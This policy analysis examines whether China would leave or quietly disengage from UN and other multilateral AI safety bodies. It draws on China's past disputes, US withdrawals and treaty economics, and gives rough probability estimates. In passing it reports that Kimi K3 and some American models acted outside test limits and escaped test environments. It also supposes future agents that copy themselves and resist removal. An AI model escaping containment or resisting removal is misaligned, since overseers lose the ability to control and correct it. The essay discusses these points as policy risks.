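Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas think governments mostly use withdrawal as a bargaining tool. In 2018 Trump threatened to take the United States out of the Universal Postal Union. He dropped the threat before the waiting period ended, after winning lower costs, particularly in comparison with China.

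A 2019 study tested nine possible causes of withdrawal from international organizations, using data on 493 organizations and about 200 withdrawals since 1945. It estimated how each one affected the likelihood that a country would leave a given organization in a given year. Two geopolitical conditions had the largest effects. Countries were more likely to leave if their goals differed from those of the other members, or if an important member had already left. Democracies were somewhat more likely to leave than other states, but less likely to leave organizations made up mostly of democracies.

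Nationalism had no clear effect on whether governments left international organizations. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas tried seven measures of it, and none was statistically significant. Governments also cited reasons related to nationalism in fewer than 3 percent of cases. The political scientist Seung-Whan Choi challenged this result with an eighth measure and found that nationalism did matter. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas replied that experts had scored governments for that measure in hindsight, so they might have rated a government as nationalist partly because it had left an organization. This makes Choi's result hard to interpret, but nationalism may still matter in a particular case.

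Most of these findings suggest that China would stay in UN bodies. It votes with the majority there on AI, while the United States is the outlier. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also find that declining powers are more likely to leave, because they expect to have less bargaining power later. Rising powers have reason to wait, and China's AI companies are catching up with America's, so Beijing can expect to negotiate from a stronger position in a few years.

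It is harder to predict how China would respond if another important member left. After Britain left the UN's industrial development agency in 2012, eight other countries followed over five years. If the United States left a UN body on AI, some governments might decide it was no longer worth their time. But China has less reason to follow a rival than Denmark or New Zealand had to follow Britain, and it would gain influence by staying.

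The research covers only formal exits, which seriously limits its use for predicting China's behavior. It leaves out cases where a government sends junior delegates, withholds information or ignores a ruling, and China has used these methods more often than formal exit.

### What Beijing broke off, and what it kept

| Dispute | What Beijing broke off or refused | What it kept |
|---|---|---|
| South China Sea, 2016 | The tribunal's hearings and ruling | Membership of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea |
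| Origins of Covid-19, 2021 | A second study that would have included audits of laboratories | Membership of the World Health Organization (WHO) |
| Visit to Taiwan by the speaker of the US House, August 2022 | Climate talks and three sets of military talks with Washington | Its place in the Paris climate agreement |
| US arms sales to Taiwan, July 2024 | Arms-control talks with Washington | Membership of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

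In August 2022, two days after Nancy Pelosi left Taiwan, China's Foreign Ministry canceled three sets of military talks with the US and suspended cooperation in five other areas, including climate, drugs and cross-border crime. The climate talks resumed after Xi and Biden met in Bali that November, but the presidents agreed to restore the main military channels only when they met in Woodside a year later. China attended the UN climate conference in November 2022 as usual, so it had punished the US without leaving the global negotiations.

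Beijing was more selective in July 2024, when it suspended consultations on arms control and nonproliferation over a dispute about Taiwan. Those consultations had begun only the previous November. But in late August it told Jake Sullivan that it was willing to hold a second round of AI talks, and in November it agreed to the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. Such a dispute can therefore halt some security talks without halting all of them. It is unclear why China did not suspend the AI talks too, though perhaps the subject was too new and the talks had too little substance for suspending them to matter.

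The Philippines brought the South China Sea case against China in 2013 under the Law of the Sea convention, which both countries had ratified. China refused to take part in the hearings. In July 2016 the tribunal found no legal basis for China's claim to historic rights over resources in much of the sea. The ruling was binding, but the tribunal has no means of enforcing it, and Beijing declared it "null and void." China has never left the convention, and it uses the parts it likes, for example to obtain rights to explore the deep seabed for minerals.

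A country that ignored a ruling on AI in the same way would still be listed as a member. This is a particular problem for a treaty like the one MIRI drafted, which depends on members accepting findings they dislike. It matters less for current AI bodies because none of them issues rulings.

China's dealings with the WHO over the origins of COVID-19 are the closest parallel to an investigation of an AI accident. An international team spent about four weeks in China in early 2021, working with Chinese scientists. The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, later said the team had difficulty obtaining raw data. That July the WHO proposed a second study that would include audits of laboratories in the area of the first identified cases. A Chinese vice minister of health rejected the plan, accusing its designers of arrogance toward science. In June 2025 the WHO's expert group on the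 virus's origins reported that it still lacked the genetic sequences of hundreds of early samples and detailed information about work at Wuhan's laboratories.

Yet China still supported the WHO. In May 2025, after Trump had ordered the United States to leave the organization, China promised it $500 million over five years and backed a new pandemic agreement. China was willing to fund global health work and help write its rules, as long as foreigners did not inspect Chinese laboratories.

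AI companies hold some of the same kinds of secrets as virology laboratories, as well as commercial ones. If a Chinese model caused a disaster abroad and a UN body asked for the logs, Beijing would probably respond as it did to the WHO's inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. It would offer a joint study, let its own experts choose what to hand over and reject an independent audit. Washington might well do the same for an American company, but only China has already refused on this scale.

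### American exits

The United States has left international bodies much more openly. On the first day of his second term, in January 2025, Trump ordered withdrawals from the WHO and the Paris climate agreement, and both took effect a year later. In July 2025 the United States announced that it would leave UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, at the end of 2026. In January 2026 Trump announced plans to leave 66 more bodies, about half of them in the UN system.

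The list of 66 is less sweeping than it looks. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas point out that the United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organizations and that only a handful of those are on the list, including one on tropical timber and another on lead and zinc. Most of the other entries outside the UN are forums, coalitions and funds. Some of the UN bodies listed have no member states. Trump did not propose leaving the UN itself, where the United States has a veto, or the World Bank, where it has the most votes.

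The United States and China both stay in institutions where they have power, but they show displeasure differently. The United States often withdraws and sometimes rejoins under the next president, while China usually stays and refuses to cooperate on the part it dislikes. An American withdrawal is easier to see, and the waiting period before it takes effect gives other members time to respond. A Chinese refusal may come only when someone asks for data in an emergency.

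UNESCO also illustrates why a government might return to a body it has left. The United States left under Reagan, returned in 2003, left again under Trump in 2018 and returned under Biden in 2023. It returned the last time partly because it did not want China to have more influence over global standards in its absence. Chinese officials can apply the same reasoning to AI, and China's membership in a multilateral body becomes more valuable when the United States leaves.

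### The case that China would leave

A Chinese official could argue for withdrawal on the grounds that Western governments kept China out of the leaders' sessions at the early summits and out of the network of safety institutes, where governments do much of the practical work on testing. The United States is also building its own groups. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the end of June 2026, 24 members had signed the declaration of Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing supplies of chips and minerals, and 35 countries including the United States had signed a joint statement on AI there. If such groups made the important decisions, the UN meetings would matter less, and China might put its engineers and money elsewhere.

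Sanctions could make that official's argument more popular in Beijing. In July, a dispute over Chinese models and possible American sanctions threatened the AI talks planned for September, according to Pakistan Today's *US-China AI dispute threatens safety dialogue* (2026). The talks went ahead, but Washington had not yet sanctioned the main Chinese developers. If it blacklisted Alibaba or DeepSeek, the resulting limits on sharing technical details could reduce Chinese participation in joint tests, even if Beijing did not order a reduction.

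A demand for inspection would be a more direct cause of withdrawal. The UN panel currently only reviews existing research. Its leaders made no policy recommendations in their first report because they thought doing so would politicize the evidence. If a later body demanded access to Chinese data centers, the WHO and South China Sea cases suggest Beijing would refuse, whatever it had signed before.

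The last possible cause is a crisis over Taiwan. Beijing has suspended talks with Washington over a visit to Taiwan and over arms sales to it, so it would almost certainly suspend them again during a blockade or a war. Multilateral work would suffer too, possibly because other members pushed China out rather than because it left. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, members of the Council of the Baltic Sea States and the UN's tourism agency suspended Russia. A small network of testing institutes could exclude China in the same way. The UN as a whole could not, because suspending a member requires the Security Council's approval and China has a veto.

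### The case that it would stay

China gives up little by belonging to the UN's AI bodies and benefits considerably. None of them requires a member to change a model, report an accident or admit an inspector. China can also use them to present itself as the responsible power while the United States votes against a panel of scientists.

The agenda also suits China. At the vote on the panel's members, China's delegate asked the experts to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries with little AI of their own, as a "core issue." Many governments agree, and China would give up a friendly majority by leaving. Tanner and colleagues report that the organizers of the Global Dialogue received more than 1,500 written submissions, and that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

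Staying also gives Chinese institutions a chance to shape technical work. At an International Telecommunication Union summit in Geneva in July, the state-linked institute CAICT launched an initiative asking organizations worldwide to pool their resources for evaluating and benchmarking large models. If foreign laboratories adopted Chinese tests, Chinese companies would find it easier to sell abroad.

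Beijing also has some reason to want safety cooperation for its own sake, since Moonshot's Kimi K3 has acted outside the limits of a test, as American models have. This is a stronger reason for direct contact with American companies than for UN meetings, because the companies know more about such accidents than most governments do.

Beijing's behavior before the September talks supports the view that it uses conditions to bargain. At the end of August it rebuked Anthropic and set terms for the talks (Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026)). Less than a month later it sent a vice premier to the first session.

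The case that China would keep its membership in multilateral AI safety bodies is much stronger than the case that it would share information with them that could embarrass the government. In all four of China's disputes, Beijing broke off talks with a rival or refused an intrusive demand, but kept its membership. The AI bodies have not yet asked for embarrassing information, so China's willingness to share it with them is untested.

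### How likely each form is

The estimates below run to the end of 2027. They are rough, and a war over Taiwan would make most of them too low.

| Form of withdrawal | Chance by the end of 2027 | What would probably come first |
|---|---|---|
| Formally leaving the UN's telecommunication agency or the ISO/IEC committee on AI | About 1 in 100 | A public threat, then written notice |
| Suspending the AI dialogue with the United States | About 1 in 4 | Canceled meetings on trade or defense |
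| Suspending its part in UN talks on AI | About 1 in 20 | A dispute over Taiwan's status or a sanctioned delegate |
| Refusing to sign a major declaration | 1 in 4 for a civilian text, 2 in 3 for a military one | Public objections to a draft |
| Taking part without substance | Already happening in part | Junior delegates, no data |
| Abandoning UN bodies for a rival forum | About 1 in 20 | The rival forum writes its own safety tests |

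The estimate for formal exit is low because withdrawals are rare and China's interests favor staying. Formal exit would also give the most warning. Good Authority, a political science website, describes it as a process that can begin with threats, followed by an announcement and a waiting period before membership ends. Most organizations require six months' to a year's notice, during which other members can offer changes.

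The US-China dialogue is the effort most exposed to a Chinese withdrawal. Beijing broke off official talks with Washington over Taiwan twice in the five years from 2022 to 2026. At that rate, the chance of at least one more break by the end of 2027 is about 35 percent (1 − e^(−0.4 × 1.07)). The 2024 break did not affect AI talks, so the chance that a dispute over Taiwan stops the AI dialogue is lower, perhaps 20 percent. Disputes over tariffs or chips could also stop it, which raises the total risk. This calculation rests on only two cases, but they show that suspending talks is a normal tool of Chinese policy.

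A suspension of the dialogue might not become public at once, because the talks have no public timetable. In late September, China's Foreign Ministry was still saying that Beijing was willing to maintain exchanges with Washington on AI (Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). If spokespeople stopped repeating that when asked, or began to say that the United States must first create the right atmosphere, a suspension would probably be close. The ministry has said nothing about the session due in November, which is a mild warning sign, but Washington has said nothing about it either.

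The figures for refusing to sign are based on China's record: it refused one of four civilian texts and two of three military ones. If one declaration of each kind came up in 2027, the chance of at least one refusal would be 1 − (¾ × ⅓), or 75 percent. RSIS doubts there will be another military summit, and without one the chance falls to 25 percent. A refusal would not necessarily be bad news, because China would be more likely to reject a text with a strict inspection clause than another one like New Delhi's. If China signed everything, that might only mean the texts required little of it.

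The most worrying form of withdrawal is for China to keep taking part but share little, because this is both likely and hard to prove. China nominates experts, gives speeches and votes in favor. It has not offered the UN bodies the results of dangerous-capability tests on its leading models, and they have not asked for them. Other governments could ask China for something small and specific, such as an anonymous summary of how one Chinese model behaved when it left its test environment. They would learn more from the answer than from another declaration. They should ask the United States for the same thing, which would also make it harder for China to dismiss the request as an attack.

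WAICO already gives China another forum, but it could use WAICO without leaving the existing ones. It created the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank a decade before WAICO and remained in the World Bank, and the two banks have financed projects together. The warning sign would be a shift of people and work to WAICO, for instance if Chinese experts stopped proposing standards in the ISO/IEC committee while WAICO published competing ones.

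A decision on the Global Dialogue may come sooner. Its second session is due in New York in May 2027, and Tanner and colleagues note that its present mandate covers no meetings after that. The General Assembly will then have to renew the mandate or let it end. China could let it lapse without leaving anything or breaking any promise, by putting no effort into a renewal. Arguing for a permanent dialogue with a serious safety agenda, and offering to help pay for it, would be better evidence of China's commitment than any of its signatures so far.

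## Could a global arrangement work without China?

If China stayed out of a safety agreement, or joined it and ignored the demanding parts, its developers would carry on without the rules. The agreement would still help against many dangers, but it could not work against a few very serious ones.

### When one absentee is enough

Each AI company can reduce fraud a little. If seven of ten companies keep scammers off their models, the scammers can move to the other three, but moving takes time and may leave them with worse tools. With smallpox, by contrast, a country could vaccinate all its own people and still have to fear the virus while it circulated anywhere else. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977, and failure there would have put every other country's success at risk.

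A dangerous open-weight model is more like smallpox, because nobody can recall it once it is published. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the resulting risk of misuse as "persistent and irreversible." If one Chinese company published a model that could help a novice make a pathogen, everyone would be exposed to that risk, however responsibly other developers behaved.

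One capable company or country can solve some problems alone. When an American company fixes a flaw in widely used software, the fix protects every Chinese user who installs it, whether or not China has signed an agreement.

| Risk | What an agreement without China could achieve |
|---|---|
| Software flaws that AI can find | Most of the benefit, because one repair protects all users who install it |
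| Fraud and deepfakes | Part of the benefit, roughly in line with the members' share of use |
| AI agents escaping from tests | Part of the benefit, while each escape does limited damage |
| Open-weight models that are very good at hacking | A delay, which defenders can use |
| Help with biological weapons | A delay, which is less useful because medical defenses take longer |
| Uncontrolled superintelligence | A delay at most, if MIRI is right that one developer could cause the whole disaster |

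These distinctions come from research on public goods, which are benefits, like clean air, that people enjoy whether or not they helped provide them. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) draw on climate change, nuclear safety and global health to ask how far that idea fits advanced AI. AI risks can change category, which makes the idea harder to apply. An escaped agent usually does limited damage today, but if future agents could copy themselves and resist removal, a single developer's accident could harm everyone.

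### An example with ten developers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten developers each have a 5 percent chance per year of releasing something dangerous, and that safety rules cut this to 1 percent. The chance of at least one dangerous release in a year is then:

- 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent, if the rules cover nobody;
- 1 − (0.99⁷ × 0.95³), or about 20 percent, if they cover seven developers;
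- 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 percent, if they cover all ten.

| Developers covered | Average number of dangerous releases per year | Average wait for the first one | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 2.5 years | 99% |
| Seven | 0.22 | 5 years | 89% |
| Ten | 0.10 | 10.5 years | 63% |

If each release does separate, limited harm, the total harm depends on the average number of releases, and covering seven developers achieves 70 percent of what covering all ten would. If a single release would be a catastrophe, covering seven would mainly delay it, and so would covering all ten, since a catastrophe within ten years would still be more likely than not. For the worst risks, then, universal membership is not enough without much stricter rules than the ones in this example.

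The calculation assumes that the three absentees behave as before. They might instead win customers from the companies that slowed down and rush to serve them, an effect economists call leakage. If each absentee's risk rose from 5 to 8 percent, the yearly chance of a dangerous release would be 27 percent instead of 20. Each one's risk would have to reach almost 14 percent to cancel the benefit of the agreement.

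The example also treats all developers as equally dangerous, which they are not. Suppose three of them have a 12 percent chance each and the other seven have 2 percent each, so the total danger is still about 40 percent. If the rules cut every member's risk by four-fifths, covering the seven safer developers lowers the total only to 34 percent, while covering the three more dangerous ones lowers it to 19 percent. How capable the non-members' models are and who can use them is therefore a better measure of an agreement than how many members it has.

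### How much China matters

In several 2026 measurements, the best Chinese or open-weight models were three to eight months behind the best closed American ones. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing center, compared models in five fields, including hacking, mathematics and software engineering. Epoch AI (2026) and Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used general indexes of ability. AISI tested hacking, and in December published *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) on the same subject.

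| Source | Model | How far behind |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May | Best open-weight models since January | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days, or 64 when its weights came out |
| AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on hacking | Level with an American model released 5 months before its weights came out |

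Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones depend on the tests used. In DeepSeek's own evaluations, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI, which included tests that are not public, put the gap at eight months. Developers can more easily prepare a model for questions they have seen, so CAISI's estimate is probably more accurate for V4 Pro. These figures also leave out the stronger models that American companies have not released.

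The trend is uncertain too. AISI found that the gap in hacking ability was six to ten months in 2025, then narrowed, and has broadly held since July. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* suggested that the American lead may be growing, because American companies use AI to speed up work on their next models.

China has a clear lead in open-weight models. Raschka's comparison put the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind the closed frontier, nearly twice as far behind as China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 of the main open models and found that Chinese ones overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then pulled further ahead. Hugging Face (2026) reports that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads from its platform in the past year. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development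 during 2025* reports that Stanford researchers found a much lower share, 17.1 percent between August 2024 and August 2025, against 15.8 percent for American developers. The periods differ, and the counting methods may too, but China comes first in both counts.

Download counts are a weak measure of danger, however. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that models with fewer than a billion parameters, far too small to be at the frontier, account for 83 percent of the platform's all-time downloads. Chinese laboratories released the largest open-weight model in nearly every month from January to August, which is a better sign of China's importance to safety.

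Companies and governments outside China use these models. Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, and a Singaporean government program adopted Qwen as a base for its model of Southeast Asian languages. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, counted more than 100,000 models that other developers had built from Qwen. Governments outside China can regulate many of these users, for example by telling a bank or a cloud company which models it may run, but they have little control over a criminal who runs a copy on private machines.

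A coalition without China would therefore have some months between a dangerous ability appearing in a closed American model and appearing in one that anyone can download. AISI calls this preparation time for defenders. Software companies can fix many flaws in three to eight months, though hospitals and power companies often take longer to install the fixes. Medical defenses take longer to develop. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months, even with exceptional funding.

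### Why treaties struggle to keep members

The economist Scott Barrett has studied for decades why states join treaties and stay in them. No world government can force a country to keep a treaty, so Barrett looks for self-enforcing agreements, in which no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Barrett (1994) examined environmental treaties in two mathematical models and found in both that self-enforcing treaties could do little to improve matters when many countries shared an environmental resource.

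A simpler example with invented numbers shows why. Ten countries can each pay a cost of 3.5 to restrain themselves, and each country that does so gives all ten a benefit of 1. If all ten take part, each gains 10 − 3.5, or 6.5. But a treaty of ten would fall apart:

1. With four members, each gains 4 − 3.5, or 0.5. If one left, the other three would be paying 3.5 for a benefit of 3, so they would stop as well. The country that left would lose its 0.5, so it stays.
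2. With five members, each gains 1.5. If one left, the other four would still find it worthwhile to continue. The country that left would get a benefit of 4 and pay nothing, so it leaves.

Only the four-country treaty is stable, because a country leaves unless its departure would end the agreement.

This result is more encouraging for AI than for the climate, because only two countries build most frontier models. Suppose each country's restraint meant a loss of 3 for itself and a benefit of 2 for both countries. If both held back, each would gain 1. If one left, the other would lose 1 by continuing alone, so it would stop too. China's absence would be so damaging because so few countries are involved, but that would also give China a reason to stay, provided each side could see what the other was doing and preferred shared restraint to victory.

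*Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) sets out three tests for a climate treaty. It must attract broad participation, its members must comply, and it must require them to change their behavior substantially. Diplomats can easily write a treaty that passes two of the tests if it fails the third. Almost every country joined the UN's 1992 climate convention and all members complied, but it did not require any of them to cut emissions. The AI declaration that 87 countries signed in New Delhi resembles that convention.

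The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required rich countries to cut emissions, and the United States refused to ratify it. Canada and Japan, worried about losing business to countries without limits, then demanded generous credit for their forests before they would ratify. The other members weakened the treaty to keep them in.

Negotiators who wanted China in an AI agreement on any terms could make the same mistake. In the example with ten developers, suppose the three absentees agree to join only if the rules are loosened, so that each developer's risk falls to 3 percent instead of 1 percent. The chance of a dangerous release would then be 26 percent, compared with 20 percent if only seven developers followed the stricter rules. The wider agreement is safer only if the looser rules bring each developer's risk below about 2.2 percent.

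Some economists think this line of research is too pessimistic. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared emissions of ozone-destroying chemicals with and without cooperation and concluded that the Montreal Protocol had a real effect. Barrett agrees that the treaty worked and attributes much of its success to its design.

### How the Montreal Protocol drew countries in

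Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans and were destroying the ozone layer. Only about two dozen countries joined at first, but now practically every country is a member.

The treaty bans trade with nonmembers in the chemicals and in products that contain them, so each new member shrank the market for the countries still outside. India had planned to expand its CFC production but joined in 1992 as its potential customers disappeared, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*.

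India also had the promise of money. From 1990, rich members paid poorer members' extra costs of complying, and had paid $2.27 billion by July 2007. In Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009), Barrett explains that the payments meant a developing country lost nothing by joining, while the trade ban meant it lost something by staying out. Developing countries also had a say in the rules, so the threat of a ban seemed legitimate.

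Members never had to carry out the threat. Barrett thinks outsiders believed it because carrying it out would have served the members' own interests, by stopping production from moving to countries without limits. The treaty restricted each member's consumption as well as its production, so no member could close a factory at home and import the same chemicals.

Diplomats originally planned to also ban trade in goods made with CFCs, even if the goods contained none. Experts found this unworkable because an inspector cannot tell from a circuit board which solvent was used to clean it.

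The treaty had other advantages that AI negotiators would lack. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists a danger that was easy to explain (skin cancer), strong scientific agreement, reasonable substitutes, and benefits large enough to justify action by some influential countries alone. DuPont, the leading American producer, also stood to make money from the substitutes. Stephen Andersen, who worked on the treaty for the US government, told Inside Climate News that companies opposed the deal until the signing and then discovered that they had more alternatives than they had admitted, though others give the industry more credit. AI companies might likewise turn out to know more about making models safe than they have had reason to use, but nobody has yet found a safe substitute that does the same work as a frontier model.

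### Could chips or markets do the same for AI?

Chips look like the obvious equivalent of CFCs, since a few countries friendly to the United States control most of the supply. A coalition could offer a reliable supply to countries that follow its safety rules. That would be a strong inducement for countries like Indonesia or Brazil, which want data centers but cannot make advanced chips.

Washington has already carried out most of its threat to withhold chips from China. Countries outside the Montreal treaty could escape its trade ban by joining, but China cannot obtain the best American chips by signing any safety agreement, so the controls give it no reason to change. Chinese companies have also adapted to the controls by concentrating on dozens of open models built on "good enough" technology, DW reports. For chips to work as an incentive the way the trade ban did, Washington would have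 to offer them as a reward for joining an agreement.

Market access could be a better lever. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals for an AI treaty, describes a plan for an international organization that would certify whether countries met agreed standards. The review compares this with the EU's AI Act, which keeps AI systems that break its rules out of the European market. It argues that if the United States and China adopted such an agreement together, other states would have a strong incentive to sign. It also mentions proposals for a joint research laboratory, whose results could be the reward for membership. *Earth stewardship* describes the economist William Nordhaus's related idea of a club whose members give each other trade benefits that outsiders don't get.

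Market access would give the coalition more leverage over China's closed models than over its open-weight ones. A company that sells access to a closed model needs paying customers, and a government can stop its banks and ministries from becoming customers. An open-weight model is free to copy, so a foreign government cannot reduce the developer's sales of it by much. The coalition could imitate Montreal's limit on consumption by allowing businesses in its territory to run only models that had passed its tests. That would reduce the reward for developing models outside the rules. It would also deprive the coalition's own start-ups of cheap models, so Beijing might doubt that members would go through with it.

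Enforcement would then be difficult when a model was built into another product or used to make one. Officials could check which model a large cloud company was running, but they could not easily tell whether a programmer had used a forbidden model to write an accounting program, or which of the 100,000 models derived from Qwen was inside a customer-service tool.

Barrett warns that punishments generally become less credible as they become more severe, and that blunt trade restrictions in support of an unfair agreement may only start a trade war. China could retaliate by withholding critical minerals. Trade restrictions would probably be more effective, though, if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models and sold access to them instead.

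### Four possible arrangements

| Arrangement | Risks it covers best | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| A coalition without China | Accidents and misuse involving closed American models; software flaws | Chinese open-weight models |
| A US-China core that others join | Nearly all frontier risks, including those that one absentee could cause | Depends entirely on relations between two governments |
| A UN body without the United States | Fraud, deepfakes and unreliable products; unequal access to AI | The most capable models |
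| Two blocs with a few shared rules | Accidents that cross borders; some misuse, such as orders for dangerous DNA | No limit on what either bloc trains or publishes |

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends a version of the coalition, a partnership between governments and companies in the United States and allied countries. It proposes the partnership as one part of a plan that also includes international bodies modeled on nuclear inspection and nonproliferation.

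A coalition can do some useful work on Chinese models without Beijing's consent. In July 2026, British and American government testers examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 between its launch and the planned release of its weights. They found it significantly weaker at hacking than the best recent models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)). If the result had been alarming, they could have warned defenders some days in advance, but they could not have stopped Moonshot from publishing the weights.

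MIRI defends the US-China core. Scher and colleagues call the two countries' participation "key to any AI agreement" and would let other powerful states join the governing council later, but they want to keep it small so that it can act quickly. Barrett's 1994 finding that small agreements are easier to sustain supports them. But a small council has a legitimacy problem. When Britain brought climate change to the UN Security Council, Barrett recalls, many countries without a seat were angry because they wanted to discuss it in the General Assembly, where every country has a vote. They would probably object more strongly to a council of two that could restrict their data centers. Payments or guaranteed access to AI might persuade them, as payments did under the Montreal Protocol.

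Beijing wants the UN at the center, but with the United States taking part. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) makes a similar case and would give the UN's scientific panel a "guiding and coordinating role." Without the United States, the panel could still provide evidence to governments without their own experts, and a majority of states could agree on labels for AI-made content. But neither the panel nor these states would have access to the American laboratories where the most dangerous AI abilities usually appear first.

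The arrangement with two blocs is closest to what already exists. People who favor small agreements between rivals defend its shared rules, though not necessarily its division into blocs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the product of a meeting of scientists from several regions, argues that some safety advances give a competitor very little advantage, and compares them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. Researchers already cooperate in this way to some extent. Bucknall and colleagues found that since 2017 American researchers have collaborated more with China than with any other country, although they write most of their AI safety papers without foreign co-authors.

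The shared rules would have to cover things that both blocs want for their own sake, such as secure test environments. Barrett and colleagues gave similar advice on climate in a 2024 article for Project Syndicate, which again called for narrow, binding agreements modeled on the Montreal Protocol instead of one treaty that covers everything. An AI agreement of this kind might deal only with DNA screening, and members could refuse to buy from companies that did not screen their orders. Chinese suppliers would then have a reason to comply whatever their government thought of the rest of AI governance.

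Only the US-China core could deal with a danger that a single developer might cause, but it is also the hardest arrangement to create. The other three arrangements can reduce ordinary harm now and could delay some of the worst harm.

### If the United States stayed out

An American absence would matter at least as much as a Chinese one. American companies are usually the first to build a model with a dangerous new ability, so without the United States, other countries would have no say over when that happens or how carefully the company tests the model. China's absence would matter later, because they would have less say over when the same ability becomes available to anyone with enough computing power.

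American developers mostly keep their best models closed, so they can still withdraw one that proves dangerous. This makes an American absence less of a problem for preventing misuse. But being able to withdraw a model doesn't help prevent loss of control, since an agent can escape during a company's own tests, before release. American companies would probably be among the three dangerous developers in the unequal version of the example, where covering the other seven hardly helped.

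If the United States stayed out, other countries would have some influence over it. European governments can keep American models that break their rules out of a large, rich market, and a company may find it simpler to meet one strict standard everywhere. But market access gives them little influence over a model that a company uses only inside its American offices. Other governments could also restrict supplies to the American chip industry, such as Dutch lithography machines or Chinese minerals. American allies depend on US military protection, though, so their threats would not be very credible.

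The countries that remained might ask for easier terms, as Canada and Japan did over the Kyoto Protocol. China could do the same and would have a good case, because a strict safety rule that bound Moonshot but not OpenAI would require China to slow down alone when it is already behind.
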